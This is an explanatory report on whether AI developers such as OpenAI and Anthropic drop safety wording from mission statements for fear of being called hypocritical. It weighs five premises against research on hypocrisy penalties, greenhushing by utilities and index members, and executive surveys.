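# Whether fear of being called hypocritical leads AI developers to drop safety language

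## The question and the argument behind it

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Most US nonprofits have to describe their mission every year on a public tax form. On its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build artificial intelligence that "safely benefits humanity". On its return for 2024, it left out the word "safely" and said its mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

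One possible explanation for an edit like this comes from other industries. Companies that advertise their virtue can lose more than other companies when something goes wrong, because people compare the failure with what the company claimed. Some companies with real environmental achievements have responded by keeping quiet about them. AI developers, the companies that build and sell large AI models, may likewise be dropping the word "safety" because they expect critics to call them hypocrites the next time one of their products does harm. The open questions are whether this is why the wording changes, and whether anyone outside the companies loses something when it does.

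### What safety language is and where it appears

Safety language is public wording in which a developer says that it or its products are safe, or that it will act safely. The definition does not cover practices such as testing, which can be much more or less extensive than a developer's statements suggest. It also excludes warnings about AI in general. An executive who tells a newspaper that AI could be dangerous is not vouching for the company's own conduct.

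Developers use safety language in three main places.

**Mission statements** are short and general, and they appear in formal documents, such as OpenAI's tax form. Another example is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This document, which a company files before selling shares to the public, gives Anthropic's legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Whether "responsible" counts as safety language is debatable, but the same page also mentions the company's commitment to AI "safety and responsibility", which clearly does count.

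A mission statement can also have legal effects, even though it may be vague. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the US tax authority can use the mission line on a nonprofit's return to judge whether the organisation is sticking to its purpose and still deserves its tax exemption. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests, so the wording of that purpose has some bearing on their duties.

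**Product marketing** is the wording of launch announcements, product pages and advertisements. A developer that introduces a new model as safer than its last one, or tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, is using safety language to sell. The reader is a possible customer who may pay for the product partly because of the claim.

Developers publish policies and promises that set out what they will do, sometimes at length. On its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices, Anthropic (2025) reported on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. The first item was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023 and ties a model's protections to how dangerous its abilities could be.

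The three differ in how well outsiders can use them to check a developer's conduct. A commitment, in the strict sense, is a statement definite enough for outsiders to tell whether the developer kept it. Companies use the word more loosely. A "commitment to AI safety" doesn't meet the strict definition because it is too vague for anyone to identify when the company broke it. A promise to publish the results of a particular test before every release would meet it. Policies are the most likely to contain such statements and mission statements probably the least, though some policies are vague and advertisements are sometimes exact.

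In this report, a "withdrawal" is the deletion or weakening of a developer's earlier public safety statement, whatever happens to the practice behind it. It is also a "retreat" if the developer weakens the practice as well. The missing "safely" on OpenAI's form is a withdrawal, but the two mission lines alone aren't enough to tell whether it was also a retreat.

### Incidents, hypocrisy and silence

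An incident is a publicly known harm or failure tied to a developer's model or conduct. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who wrote about OpenAI's edit in early 2026, mentions several that led to lawsuits against OpenAI alleging psychological manipulation, wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. The harm has to be public because a failure that nobody hears of cannot damage a reputation. No court needs to have ruled on it, since customers and investors react to the news, and a verdict may come years later or never.

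The hypocrisy penalty is the extra loss a company suffers after an incident because it had claimed to be good in that respect. In *Hypocrisy penalty*, a summary of their research on large US companies, Connelly and Trudell report that after news of misconduct, share prices fell 1.5% overnight at companies that had talked a lot about their virtue and 0.4% at companies that had talked about it less or not at all. The penalty is the difference, 1.1 percentage points, which they put at more than half a billion dollars for an average company in their sample.

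Greenhushing is when a company deliberately says little about its real environmental goals or achievements, whereas greenwashing makes its record look better than it is. According to MIT Sloan's *What is greenhushing?*, companies that greenhush face pressure from both activists who call out false green claims and, in the United States, state officials who condemn investing on environmental and social grounds. Some evidence suggests that fear of looking hypocritical can be enough by itself to keep companies quiet. *Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017) describes companies that, for this reason, withheld news of certifications they had earned.

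Greenhushing means understating real environmental achievements, so a company with none is not greenhushing when it says nothing. The AI counterpart is a developer that understates its safety work. A developer that cut its safety work and then cut the wording to match would not be comparable to an environmental leader that stays quiet, and calling this "hushing" would make it sound better than it is.

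### The five premises

The suspicion that AI developers are going quiet for fear of the hypocrisy charge, and that the public is worse off for it, is really several claims joined together. Written out, they are:

1. Safety claims raise the cost of an incident.
2. Developers foresee this.
3. Saying less is cheaper for them than the alternatives.
4. This is why safety language has softened.
5. The softened wording removes a commitment that outsiders could have used.

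Premise 1 applies the hypocrisy penalty to AI. Jason Jay, who directs the sustainability programme at MIT Sloan, explains how such a penalty could arise among companies that make green claims. The claims raise expectations, the expectations bring scrutiny, and the scrutiny ends in a "gotcha". More people look for failures, and each failure they find looks worse next to the claim. Some academics hold that talk of virtue instead works as a buffer, so that a company with a good name gets the benefit of the doubt when something goes wrong. Connelly and Trudell take their result as evidence against the buffer, but it comes from letters to shareholders, which they scored for general qualities such as integrity and empathy. Safety claims about a chatbot are a different sort of talk, and both OpenAI and Anthropic made many of theirs when they had no publicly traded shares to lose value.

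People inside AI companies seldom write publicly about whether they expect the penalty. A share prospectus is an exception, because it has to warn investors about what could hurt the business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its public positions and "stated values" had already drawn criticism from powerful politicians. The company said the possible results included investigations, selective use of the rules and worse treatment in government contracts.

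So at least one leading developer does expect backlash for what it says. Premise 2, though, is about the penalty for hypocrisy, which requires both a claim and an incident that makes the claim look false. A company can face political backlash merely for taking a position, even if none of its products fails. Anthropic's warning about politicians therefore supports the general idea that developers weigh the consequences of speaking, but leaves open whether they consider the risk of looking hypocritical.

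Premise 3 is a comparison, so it depends on the developer's other options. The developer could keep the claim and spend whatever it takes to live up to it, keep the claim and change nothing in the hope that no incident comes, or replace a broad claim with a narrower one and publish the evidence. *'Greenhushing' is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan, 2025) recommends roughly the last option to service companies such as hotels. The managers the researchers interviewed feared accusations of greenwashing. The researchers argue that a business could protect its reputation by being open if it has made a real effort and can show what it did.

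Companies usually talk about their virtue because they hope to gain higher sales, warmer investors or better staff, so a company that goes quiet gives up some of those benefits. An AI developer could lose a lot if customers or researchers choose it partly for its reputation on safety. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy despite the risks it had just described. Policy advocacy is not quite safety language, but the example suggests that staying quiet may not be the better choice for every company.

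Premise 4 moves the argument from incentives to history by making two factual claims. The first is that safety language has softened across developers and over time, which a single edited mission statement cannot establish. The second is that the reasoning in premises 1 to 3 caused the softening. A company can have a motive for doing something and still do it for another reason. Ebrahim reads the change in OpenAI's mission as a sign that the company now ranks profit above the safety of its products. But a developer might make the same deletion to stay out of a political fight or because its lawyers disliked an open-ended promise, so the edited sentence alone cannot establish the motive.

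Premise 5 is about what happens after a developer drops safety language. Ebrahim worries that when neither OpenAI's nonprofit foundation nor the business it partly owns mentions safety in its mission, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. Nieto-Garcia and colleagues have a similar worry about greenhushing, because consumers can hold a company to account more easily when it communicates openly.

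Premise 5 is true only if the old wording was a commitment in the strict sense and somebody outside the company, such as a regulator, court, customer or journalist, could use it. "Safely benefits humanity" might well not be a strict commitment, because it contains no test or deadline, and reasonable people could disagree for years about whether OpenAI was living up to it. But a regulator with the power to review an organisation's purpose may be able to use even a loose phrase, and it is easier to ask a board how it is keeping its promise of safety if it has made one.

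### Cause and consequence

Premises 1 to 4 are about why developers changed their wording, and premise 5 is about what outsiders lost as a result. Either part can be true even if the other is false.

The reason for a deletion doesn't determine how much outsiders lose by it. A developer might delete a phrase for fear of being called hypocritical, but if the phrase was too vague for any regulator, court or journalist to use, outsiders lose very little. Premise 5 is then false for that phrase, even though the account of the cause is right. A developer might instead delete a precise promise because an investor asked it to. Fear of hypocrisy then plays no part, but outsiders still lose a promise they could have checked. Ebrahim's position is close to this second case, since he thinks the loss of accountability is real and explains the edit by the pursuit of profit.

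Some of the four premises about cause can be true while others are false. If executives wrongly believed that safety claims carried a hypocrisy penalty, they would still go quiet. Premise 1 would then be false, and so would premise 2, because nobody can foresee a penalty that doesn't exist. Yet fear of being called a hypocrite would still explain the silence. Conversely, the penalty could be large and well documented, but the people who write mission statements might never have considered it.

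The two parts also need different evidence. Finding out why a developer changed its wording would mean looking at what its executives and lawyers said at the time, what else was happening in the company that year, and whether the edits followed incidents or something else, such as a new investor or a change of government. The motive hardly matters for finding out what outsiders lost. That would mean comparing the exact words before and after, and looking at what courts, regulators and campaigners have managed to do with similar wording.

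## The hypocrisy penalty: when a good reputation makes a failure cost more

Premise 1, that safety claims make an incident more damaging to the developer, can't be true of every claim and every incident, because people don't treat every broken promise as hypocrisy. Psychologists and management researchers have studied which ones people see as hypocritical.

### Which failures people call hypocrisy

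People use the word "hypocrisy" for at least three things. One is a mismatch between words and deeds. Another is faking a motive, as when a company professes a concern it doesn't have in order to win customers. People also sometimes use it when a company meant what it said but couldn't deliver.

Volkswagen is a clear case of false motive because it professed a strong commitment to the environment while systematically cheating on emissions tests. Lewin and Warren (2024), in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information*, contrast it with TOMS, which pledged to donate shoes to people in need for every pair it sold. TOMS fell short, and critics argued that the donations hurt the people they were supposed to help. It also faced charges of hypocrisy, although its intentions may have been good.

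Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018), in *From inconsistency to hypocrisy*, offer a model of why people condemn some mismatches between words and deeds and excuse others. An audience first has to notice the mismatch, and then it looks for a reason. People condemn the speaker if they conclude that he or she was claiming an unearned moral benefit, such as trust, a reputation for virtue or the right to judge others. They are more forgiving if they attribute the mismatch to an outside obstacle, weak will or a genuine change of heart.

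If the model is right, an AI developer could break a safety promise without looking like a hypocrite. Suppose it promises that its chatbot won't encourage self-harm and tests the chatbot carefully, but the chatbot fails in a kind of conversation nobody anticipated. Customers may be furious, but they would have much more reason to call the developer a hypocrite if internal emails showed that it had skipped the tests to meet a launch date.

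Experiments on individuals support the idea that people resent hypocrisy because of the unearned benefit. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue that condemning a behaviour signals that you don't do it yourself, and that people dislike hypocrites because the signal is false. Their first study had 619 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Participants read about situations such as a student cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the cheating, but only when they had no information about how that character behaved. Later studies showed that condemning others improved a character's reputation more than directly claiming to behave well. Participants also thought worse of people who condemned something they secretly did than of people who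 falsely denied doing it. By the same logic, a developer that accuses its rivals of recklessness may be taking a bigger risk than one that only describes its own product as safe.

Jordan and colleagues also tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behaviour and admit that they sometimes do it too. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help. If this carries over to companies, a developer could advertise its safety work, report that its chatbot still gives dangerous advice now and then, and be penalised no more for such an incident than a developer that never mentioned safety. A general warning that AI is risky would probably protect it less, because the warning doesn't correct the false impression that its own chatbot doesn't give dangerous advice.

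Lack of ability may be a weaker excuse for companies than for people. In Lewin and Warren's largest experiment, 450 people, nearly all in the UK, saw charts in which a company reported that its social and environmental record was improving. Some then read that *Forbes* had named the company among America's most irresponsible for lobbying against carbon rules. Others read that *Forbes* had named it for making no progress on its goals, and a control group read nothing more. Lewin and Warren found no significant difference between the lobbying and no-progress groups in how hypocritical the company seemed, even though lobbying suggests a false motive and a lack of progress suggests only a poor result.

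But participants could reasonably conclude that the company had lied, because it had just shown them charts of steady improvement. In an earlier study, Lewin and Warren asked 338 students to compare two situations. In one, a company reported improvement while a news outlet reported decline, and in the other, both reported decline. On average, the students preferred the company that admitted its decline, and about a third of the explanations for that preference mentioned that the company wasn't lying. So the experiments don't show that people punish a company for trying and failing if it is candid about the failure.

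### What the penalty costs

*Virtue Rhetoric in Investor Communications* (Zachary, Connelly and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct market study of the penalty and the source of the share price falls that Connelly and Trudell report. It covers companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, over 12 years. The researchers scored the letters to shareholders and searched more than half a million news articles for misconduct, which ranged from a chief executive's dismissal for sexual misconduct to unfair treatment of employees. About a quarter of the companies engaged in misconduct in any given year.

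This design is better than a questionnaire in that investors were trading with real money. But companies choose how much to talk about virtue, and those that talk about it most may have customers or shareholders who care more about ethics than usual. Their shares might then have fallen further whatever was in the letters. A fall over one night also doesn't show how much of the value came back.

The penalty depended on what investors expected the company to earn. Connelly and Trudell write that there was no penalty for companies that investors expected to do well, but in the journal article's abstract the relationship is only "less strong" for companies with high expected value. Miles Zachary, the article's lead author, drew practical advice from this in IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023). He suggested that a company with a good outlook can more or less ignore the risk of talking about its values,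 but that one with a poor outlook should talk about them only if it truly believes misconduct is unlikely.

This exception counts against premise 1, because investors in the leading AI developers are mostly paying for future growth. If the S&P 500 results apply to these investors, the hypocrisy penalty would be small, at least while they stay optimistic. A developer that had fallen behind its rivals would risk a larger penalty. A leading developer that dropped its safety language purely to protect its valuation would probably be avoiding only a small loss.

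Customers may be less forgiving. According to *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019), which draws on two experiments and ten years of data on 3,308 firms, people buy less from companies that falsely claim to be responsible, because they trust those companies less. They were less likely to punish companies in industries that already had an ethical stigma, such as tobacco and gambling. If AI acquired a similar stigma, a developer that had made a safety claim would probably lose fewer sales over it after an incident, though the claim might also win fewer customers beforehand.

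A company that looks hypocritical may also struggle to attract staff. Lewin and Warren showed 156 UK adults a page of sustainability goals from a fictional construction equipment maker. Those who also read that the company had spent money to block action on climate change saw it as more hypocritical, and the more hypocritical participants thought it was, the less interested they were in working for it, investing in it or buying from it. AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom chose their employer for its stance on safety, so the effect on recruitment could matter more to them than to most companies.

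Experiments like this can exaggerate the penalty because the comparison group reads no bad news. In another of Lewin and Warren's studies, 300 people in the US saw part of a sustainability report by Caterpillar, a real equipment maker. Some then read that the company had spent more than $16 million on lobbying, largely to block climate action. This group rated Caterpillar 5.27 out of 7 for hypocrisy, while those who saw only the report rated it 3.03. Much of that gap may have come from the lobbying itself, which would look bad even for a company with no sustainability report.

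Lewin and Warren better isolated the effect of the contradiction by separately varying an invented company's own report and the news about it. Among 185 usable responses, the average hypocrisy rating was 4.34 when the two sources conflicted and 3.81 otherwise. This penalty of about half a point is much smaller than one would expect from the Caterpillar result.

### When a good record protects a company

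Some experimental evidence supports the opposing view, that a good reputation reduces the damage from a failure. Godfrey (2005) compared a record of good works to insurance. Chen, Hang and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in four experiments in *Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*.

In one of them, 190 British adults read about an invented retailer. One group learned that it was a leader in fighting rural youth unemployment. It gave £2 million a year whether or not it made a profit, and its employees spent 240,000 paid hours helping charities. A second group learned that it gave far less than the industry average and nothing in some bad years. A third group learned nothing about its charitable work. Everyone then read that the number of birds on a wetland had dropped by 55%, and that university researchers blamed the retailer's new store.

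The retailer with the strong record got an average hypocrisy rating of 3.76 out of 7, compared with 4.13 with no record and 4.50 with the weak one. Chen and colleagues traced the difference to how participants judged the retailer's motives. Those who knew of the strong record were more likely to believe that the retailer's concern for society was genuine. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 325 people and a different misdeed, the strong record helped again (3.75), but the weak record (4.42) was about as bad as none (4.50), which suggests that token good works don't protect a company from seeming hypocritical.

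Lewin and Warren came to the opposite conclusion about reputation. Their experiment with 450 people used two real companies, Clorox, which had ranked near the top of a US poll on corporate reputation, and Monsanto, which had ranked near the bottom. Bad news raised Clorox's hypocrisy rating about twice as much as Monsanto's. News that the company had made no progress on its goals raised the rating by 1.3 points for Clorox and 0.62 for Monsanto, and news of the lobbying raised it by 1.27 and 0.52.

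The two results can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues compared how hypocritical companies seemed after the misdeed, whereas Lewin and Warren measured how much the bad news changed people's view of each company. Participants already thought poorly of Monsanto, so their opinion of it had less room to fall. A company with a good reputation can fall further than one with a bad reputation and still end up better regarded. A developer deciding whether to build a reputation for safety should therefore consider where it would end up as well as how far it would fall, but premise 1 covers only how far it would fall.

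The studies also differ in whether they looked at deeds or words. Chen and colleagues gave their retailer a record of contributing money and staff time year after year, while Zachary and colleagues scored the language in shareholder letters, which takes little effort to write. I would expect deeds and words to have different effects. Together, the studies fit a fairly simple account in which easy talk makes a failure worse and action that takes real resources makes it look more like an accident. If so, premise 1 is better supported for a developer that mostly talks about safety than for one whose safety work is well known.

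Not every study finds that a record of good works helps. In *The effect of bad reputation*, Shim and Yang (2016) showed people news about a company before they read a statement about its good works. They varied the company's reputation, whether it was in a crisis, and whether it had helped the same community before. People thought the company most hypocritical when a bad reputation or a crisis led them to suspect an ulterior motive. As Chen and colleagues note, a history of good works made no difference to how hypocritical the company seemed. An AI developer that announces a safety programme in the middle of a scandal should therefore expect suspicion, even if it has run such programmes for years.

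### What decides which effect wins

The penalty depends heavily on whether a company fails in the same area as its earlier good works. Cen April Yue and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 361 and 291 US adults, which the Institute for Public Relations has summarised. Participants rated a company's hypocrisy at roughly 5.5 out of 7 when the areas matched, compared with 4 when they were different. Investors seem to make the same distinction. Janney and Gove (2011) studied companies that had backdated stock options, a breach of good corporate governance. According to Effron and colleagues' account of the study, share prices fell further at companies that had previously run governance initiatives than at companies whose initiatives were about something else.

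This counts in favour of premise 1. A safety claim and a safety incident nearly always concern the same area, so a developer known for safety is open to a charge of hypocrisy where its reputation should protect it. Chen and colleagues also found that a strong record gave less protection when the misdeed was in the same area as the record. Yue and colleagues found no benefit from a stronger commitment in that situation. The hypocrisy rating was 5.22 when the company's commitment had been high and 5.23 when it had been low.

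When it is unclear whether a company did wrong, a good reputation helps it. Effron and colleagues describe an experiment about a white executive who promoted five white employees and passed over two black ones. If he privately said that black people were unsuited to management, participants thought him more hypocritical when he had campaigned for racial equality. If he said instead that the two employees happened to be the weakest performers, participants condemned him less when he had campaigned for equality.

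In many AI incidents, the developer's responsibility is unclear at first. When a family sues over a suicide that followed long conversations with a chatbot, outsiders can't immediately tell how much the chatbot contributed or what its developer knew. A reputation for safety could help the developer at that stage, then hurt it badly if documents showed managers had ignored warnings.

People judge a company more harshly if it adopts a policy and then breaks it than if it misbehaves and then adopts the policy, because they can read the later promise as a change of heart. They also see more hypocrisy when someone abandons a position taken on moral grounds than one taken on practical grounds. A developer that presents safety as a duty to humanity may therefore be taking a greater risk than one that presents it as a feature customers will pay for. The penalty also varies by culture. Americans punished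 people more heavily for breaking their own stated principles than Japanese and Indonesian participants did.

### Evidence from AI companies

It is hard to find experiments that show people an AI developer's safety claim, follow it with an incident and measure the extra blame. There is some evidence that what developers say differs from what they do. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes a study by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson that compared what the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok said about "responsible AI" with what they did, and found a striking gap. But such a gap hurts a developer only if people notice it and hold it against the company. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research on the subject, suggests that users may trust a company less if they think it is only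 pretending to follow ethical guidelines.

The closest experiment concerns companies' honesty about using AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 US adults to imagine buying health insurance and then learning that it covered less than they had hoped. The insurer claimed either to use AI or not to use it, and participants then learned whether the claim was true. An insurer that falsely denied using AI did worse than one that truthfully denied it, and participants' sense of betrayal explained the difference. An insurer that falsely claimed to use AI did no worse than one that really used it.

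Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla think people have come to expect companies to exaggerate about AI. If people discount safety claims in the same way, the hypocrisy penalty for AI developers could be small. However, a safety promise differs from a boast about technology because people who rely on the promise can get hurt. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that people blame companies more for AI failures if the companies overstated what their AI could do. This finding is closer to premise 1, although it concerns claims about capability rather than safety. De Freitas adds that one AI failure can lower trust in other AI systems, so a developer that keeps quiet about safety may still lose trust after a rival's incident.

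It is also unclear how much of the blame would reach the developer. YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who was most to blame when a chatbot gives wrong information, and 54% chose the company using the chatbot, while 26% chose its developer. A developer that sells its model to banks and airlines may therefore escape some of the blame, but one that runs its own chatbot is both the developer and the company using it.

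Openness has benefits that studies of the penalty leave out. In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) showed 270 people in the US and 275 in China either more or less transparent communication from an AI company. Greater transparency made people more willing to engage with the company's product, mainly because they felt better informed and saw the company as more accountable. The experiment didn't include an incident, so we can't tell from it whether those gains would survive one.

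The basic psychology probably applies to AI developers too. People resent a company for taking credit it hasn't earned, especially when it fails at the thing it boasted about. The size of the penalty is much less certain. In the experiments, participants read the claim and the bad news within minutes of each other. Most people who use a chatbot have never read its developer's mission statement, and would learn of a contradiction only if a journalist or campaigner pointed it out. A slogan in an advertisement for parents is easier to remember, so it would probably damage the company more after an incident involving a child.

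Even a large penalty would change a developer's wording only if its executives expected it. In a study that Effron and colleagues describe as preliminary, Effron and Kakkar asked people to record a video praising a value such as environmentalism and then write about a time they had failed to live up to it. The participants underestimated how much the contrast would lower others' opinion of their character. Executives who made the same mistake would keep making safety claims they might later regret, and premise 2 would be false of them. At least some environmental leaders don't make this mistake, since the companies Carlos and Lewis studied kept quiet about certifications they could have advertised.

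## Greenhushing: what it is and what causes it

Greenhushing means deliberately saying little about real environmental goals or achievements. A small manufacturer that cuts its emissions but never thinks to tell anyone isn't greenhushing, because its silence isn't deliberate.

Researchers define greenhushing differently. Hulbert (2026), in *Sounds of silence*, quotes a study by Sonam Singh and colleagues that counts companies as greenhushing if they "undertake substantive environmental improvements but choose not to communicate them". By that definition, up to a quarter of firms do it. MIT Sloan instead defines greenhushing as downplaying goals to avoid public comment and uninformed scrutiny. Because that definition includes a motive, it might exclude a company that stayed quiet because its lawyers advised it to. It is more useful to leave the motive out, so that the reasons for the silence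 can be investigated.

### Telling silence apart from retreat

Four hypothetical AI developers each test every new chatbot for dangerous advice and say on their websites that they are "committed to safety". Then each makes a change.

| Developer | Its tests | Its wording | Name for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Keeps them | Deletes the sentence and stops mentioning the tests | Understatement |
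| Retreating | Cuts them | Deletes the sentence | Retreat |
| Boastful | Cuts them | Keeps the sentence | AI counterpart of greenwashing |
| Precise | Keeps them | Replaces the sentence with a promise to publish its self-harm test results before every release | A commitment in place of a vague claim |

The quiet, retreating and precise developers have each withdrawn a public safety statement, but only the quiet one is doing what greenhushing companies do. After the precise developer's change, outsiders can tell if it breaks its word, which they could hardly do before.

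Researchers who study greenwashing use a similar grid. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) sorts companies by how much they talk about the environment and how well they perform. Its "vocal green" companies talk a lot and perform well, its "silent green" companies perform well but say little, and its greenwashing companies talk a lot and perform badly. The precise developer has no obvious place on this grid, which measures how much a company says but not whether anyone can check its claims.

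An outsider who compared old and new versions of the websites would see the same deletion from the quiet developer and the retreating one. To tell them apart, the outsider would need to know how many tests each developer ran before and after the edit, how much time the testers had before a launch, and whether bad results ever delayed a product. Former employees, court filings or an independent evaluator with access to the company might supply some of this. The quiet developer has itself chosen not to publish the evidence that would show it hasn't retreated.

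Anyone who looks only for deletions will miss the boastful developer, because nothing in its wording reveals it. A researcher who only counted uses of the word "safety" would record the precise developer as going quiet, even though its new promise is public and easy to find.

### Utilities that understated their progress

Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, could measure understatement directly because US electric utilities had given the government two sets of figures. Utilities reported the first set, their cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, to a voluntary Department of Energy register. Its loose rules let a utility choose its own baseline and report on either the whole company or a single project. The second set, their fuel use, went to the federal energy regulator on a compulsory form. A company officer had to certify the form, and false figures could bring large penalties.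 No utility had a practical way of capturing carbon at the time, so Kim and Lyon could calculate actual emissions from the fuel used.

They then calculated the gap between the two as (R − A) / R, where R is the cut a utility reported and A is the cut it actually made. A utility that reported a cut of 100,000 tonnes and achieved 120,000 would score −0.2, an understatement equal to 20% of its reported figure. The sample covered 54 utilities from 1995 to 2003, for a total of 396 firm-years (one company in one year). The median utility overstated its cuts by 5.5%. Many reports were close to accurate, but many others understated the cuts.

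Utilities tended to exaggerate when they were growing. Kim and Lyon think this is because a growing utility needs permits for new plants, and regulators treat companies that look green more favorably. Understatement was more common in states that had deregulated their electricity markets. Regulators had guaranteed utilities a fair return on their investments, but after deregulation utilities had to answer to shareholders, who might see voluntary emission cuts as a waste of money. Kim and Lyon cite earlier studies in which share prices fell about 1% after news of such cuts. In deregulated markets, utilities also understated more when their profits were low, which is when shareholders would be least patient.

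The utilities were apparently hiding good deeds from investors who disliked the cost, rather than from activists who might accuse them of hypocrisy. Pressure from environmentalists seemed to make the reports more accurate. Where more residents belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, growing utilities exaggerated less and unprofitable ones understated less.

Kim and Lyon's estimates vary so widely that they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. In one version of the calculation, a $1 billion fall in net income in a deregulated market was associated with 15.7% more understatement. In another, which accounted for Sierra Club membership, the figure was 188.1% in a state with no members and 133.4% in a state with average membership. Kim and Lyon also inferred investor pressure from deregulation and low profits, and didn't observe anyone applying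 it.

The sample includes only utilities that chose to join the voluntary register, so it may miss the companies most afraid of their critics. Kim and Lyon had earlier found that pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join. They also found that utilities outside the register cut their emissions overall, while those inside it increased theirs but reported reductions. Some of the utilities that stayed out may have kept quiet about their cuts because they feared accusations of greenwashing, though others may have seen no benefit in the paperwork.

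An AI developer could have the same reason as the deregulated utilities to understate its safety work. If its investors think long testing delays products and wastes computing power, it might test carefully but tell them little about it. Its silence would then have nothing to do with hypocrisy and should be greatest when money is short.

### Companies that kept quiet about an award

The best evidence that fear of being called hypocritical causes greenhushing comes from Carlos and Lewis, who studied members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index from 1999 to 2014. The index lists companies that its compilers regard as leaders in sustainability. Membership is hard to earn, and a company would normally want to publicize it. Carlos and Lewis searched sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory filings and found that most members had promoted their place on the index.

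Publicity became much more common as the index grew better known. According to the researchers' post for the LSE Business Review, 15% of members publicised their status in 1999 and 78% did in 2014. The silent members the study examines were therefore a minority in the later years.

Members were less likely to publicise their place on the index if they had recently had an environmental setback, such as an oil spill or a lawsuit, or if activists had recently targeted them over the environment. Members that already had strong green reputations faced a greater threat of looking hypocritical.

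A strong reputation makes the threat worse because people expect more of the company, even though its reputation also makes its story more convincing. If a company known for its green record publicizes an award just after activists have accused it of polluting, it invites people to compare the award with the accusation. A company with a poor reputation has less to lose, and might even use the award as an independent answer to its critics. This fits the experiments in which people saw more hypocrisy when a company failed in the same area as its earlier good works. Carlos and Lewis also found that the threat of looking hypocritical was greater when audiences understood and valued the certification.

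Carlos and Lewis tested a simpler explanation, that companies in trouble stop promoting themselves because their managers are busy and any cheerful announcement may look tasteless. They compared environmental attacks with attacks about other matters. An accusation about how a company treats its workers is also bad news, but it doesn't contradict an environmental award. If the simpler explanation were right, both kinds of attack should have silenced companies. The researchers found that members withheld their status when the attack appeared to contradict what the certification implied, as one would expect if they feared looking hypocritical.

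Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a chip maker, is their clearest example. It belonged to the index for 14 years in a row and said so in every annual sustainability report except those from a two-year period when it faced an environmental lawsuit over its plan to build a campus in an environmentally sensitive area.

AMD's silence fits the theory, but the company's lawyers could have caused it, since a company defending itself in court has good reason to say as little as possible about the subject of the case. The comparison with other kinds of attack doesn't rule this out, because a lawyer would advise against environmental statements in an environmental case but might not worry about them in a labour dispute. The companies that activists had targeted are more helpful evidence, because activists can attack a company without suing it, and legal caution is then a less likely reason for saying nothing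 about an award.

Carlos and Lewis inferred the motive from what companies published and when. Fear of hypocrisy fits the pattern best, but they had no direct evidence that companies left out their membership for that reason. Some managers may have thought their company no longer deserved it, which would look the same in the data. They also found only that companies became less likely to publicize their membership, so some may well have kept advertising it while under attack.

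### What executives say in surveys

Researchers can survey executives about their motives, though executives may not answer frankly. The best-known surveys come from South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy. For South Pole's *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022), the research firm Sapio put multiple-choice questions to 1,220 organisations in 12 regions, nearly all with more than 1,000 employees. Every respondent made decisions about corporate social responsibility, so the sample leaned towards companies that already took climate change seriously.

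South Pole asked about science-based targets, which are goals for cutting emissions at the pace climate science requires. Of the respondents, 72% said their organisation had set or committed to one, and 23% said it had set one but didn't plan to publicise it. The report describes the 23% as a share of all respondents, but the press release, South Pole's *Going green, then going dark* (2022), describes it as one in four of the companies with targets, which would be a smaller group.

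Even these companies may not have been completely silent. The Science Based Targets initiative, which validates such targets, lists every one it approves on its website. But South Pole counted any target a company claimed to have, approved or not. Some respondents may therefore have had a weak target that would not have held up to public scrutiny, in which case their silence isn't greenhushing.

The 2022 report says the exact reasons for the silence "remain unclear". It suggests scrutiny by the media and campaigners, doubts about meeting the targets, and a lack of confidence in discussing technical matters as possible reasons, and adds that a science-based target might have become too ordinary to announce. Heavy emitters had told South Pole's staff that they feared accusations of greenwashing and lawsuits over false claims, but this evidence was anecdotal.

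The next survey covered 1,400 companies and produced a more dramatic headline. South Pole's *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024) reports that 58% were planning to communicate less, but that figure applies only to companies that found communicating about climate action as hard as before or harder. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* omits this condition and gives the 58% as a share of all the companies surveyed. Since 44% of the whole sample said that communication had become harder, the group made up at least 44% of the sample, and 58% of it is at least about 26% of the sample. Grist, which covered the survey when it came out, reported instead that 70% of the companies were hiding their climate goals.

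In South Pole's *Net Zero Report 2024* (2024), 18% of companies said they didn't plan to publicise their science-based targets, compared with 23% when South Pole asked a similar question in its 2022 survey. The two percentages may not be shares of the same kind of group, so the drop could be meaningless. But it doesn't fit well with the 2024 report's claim that greenhushing is "the new normal".

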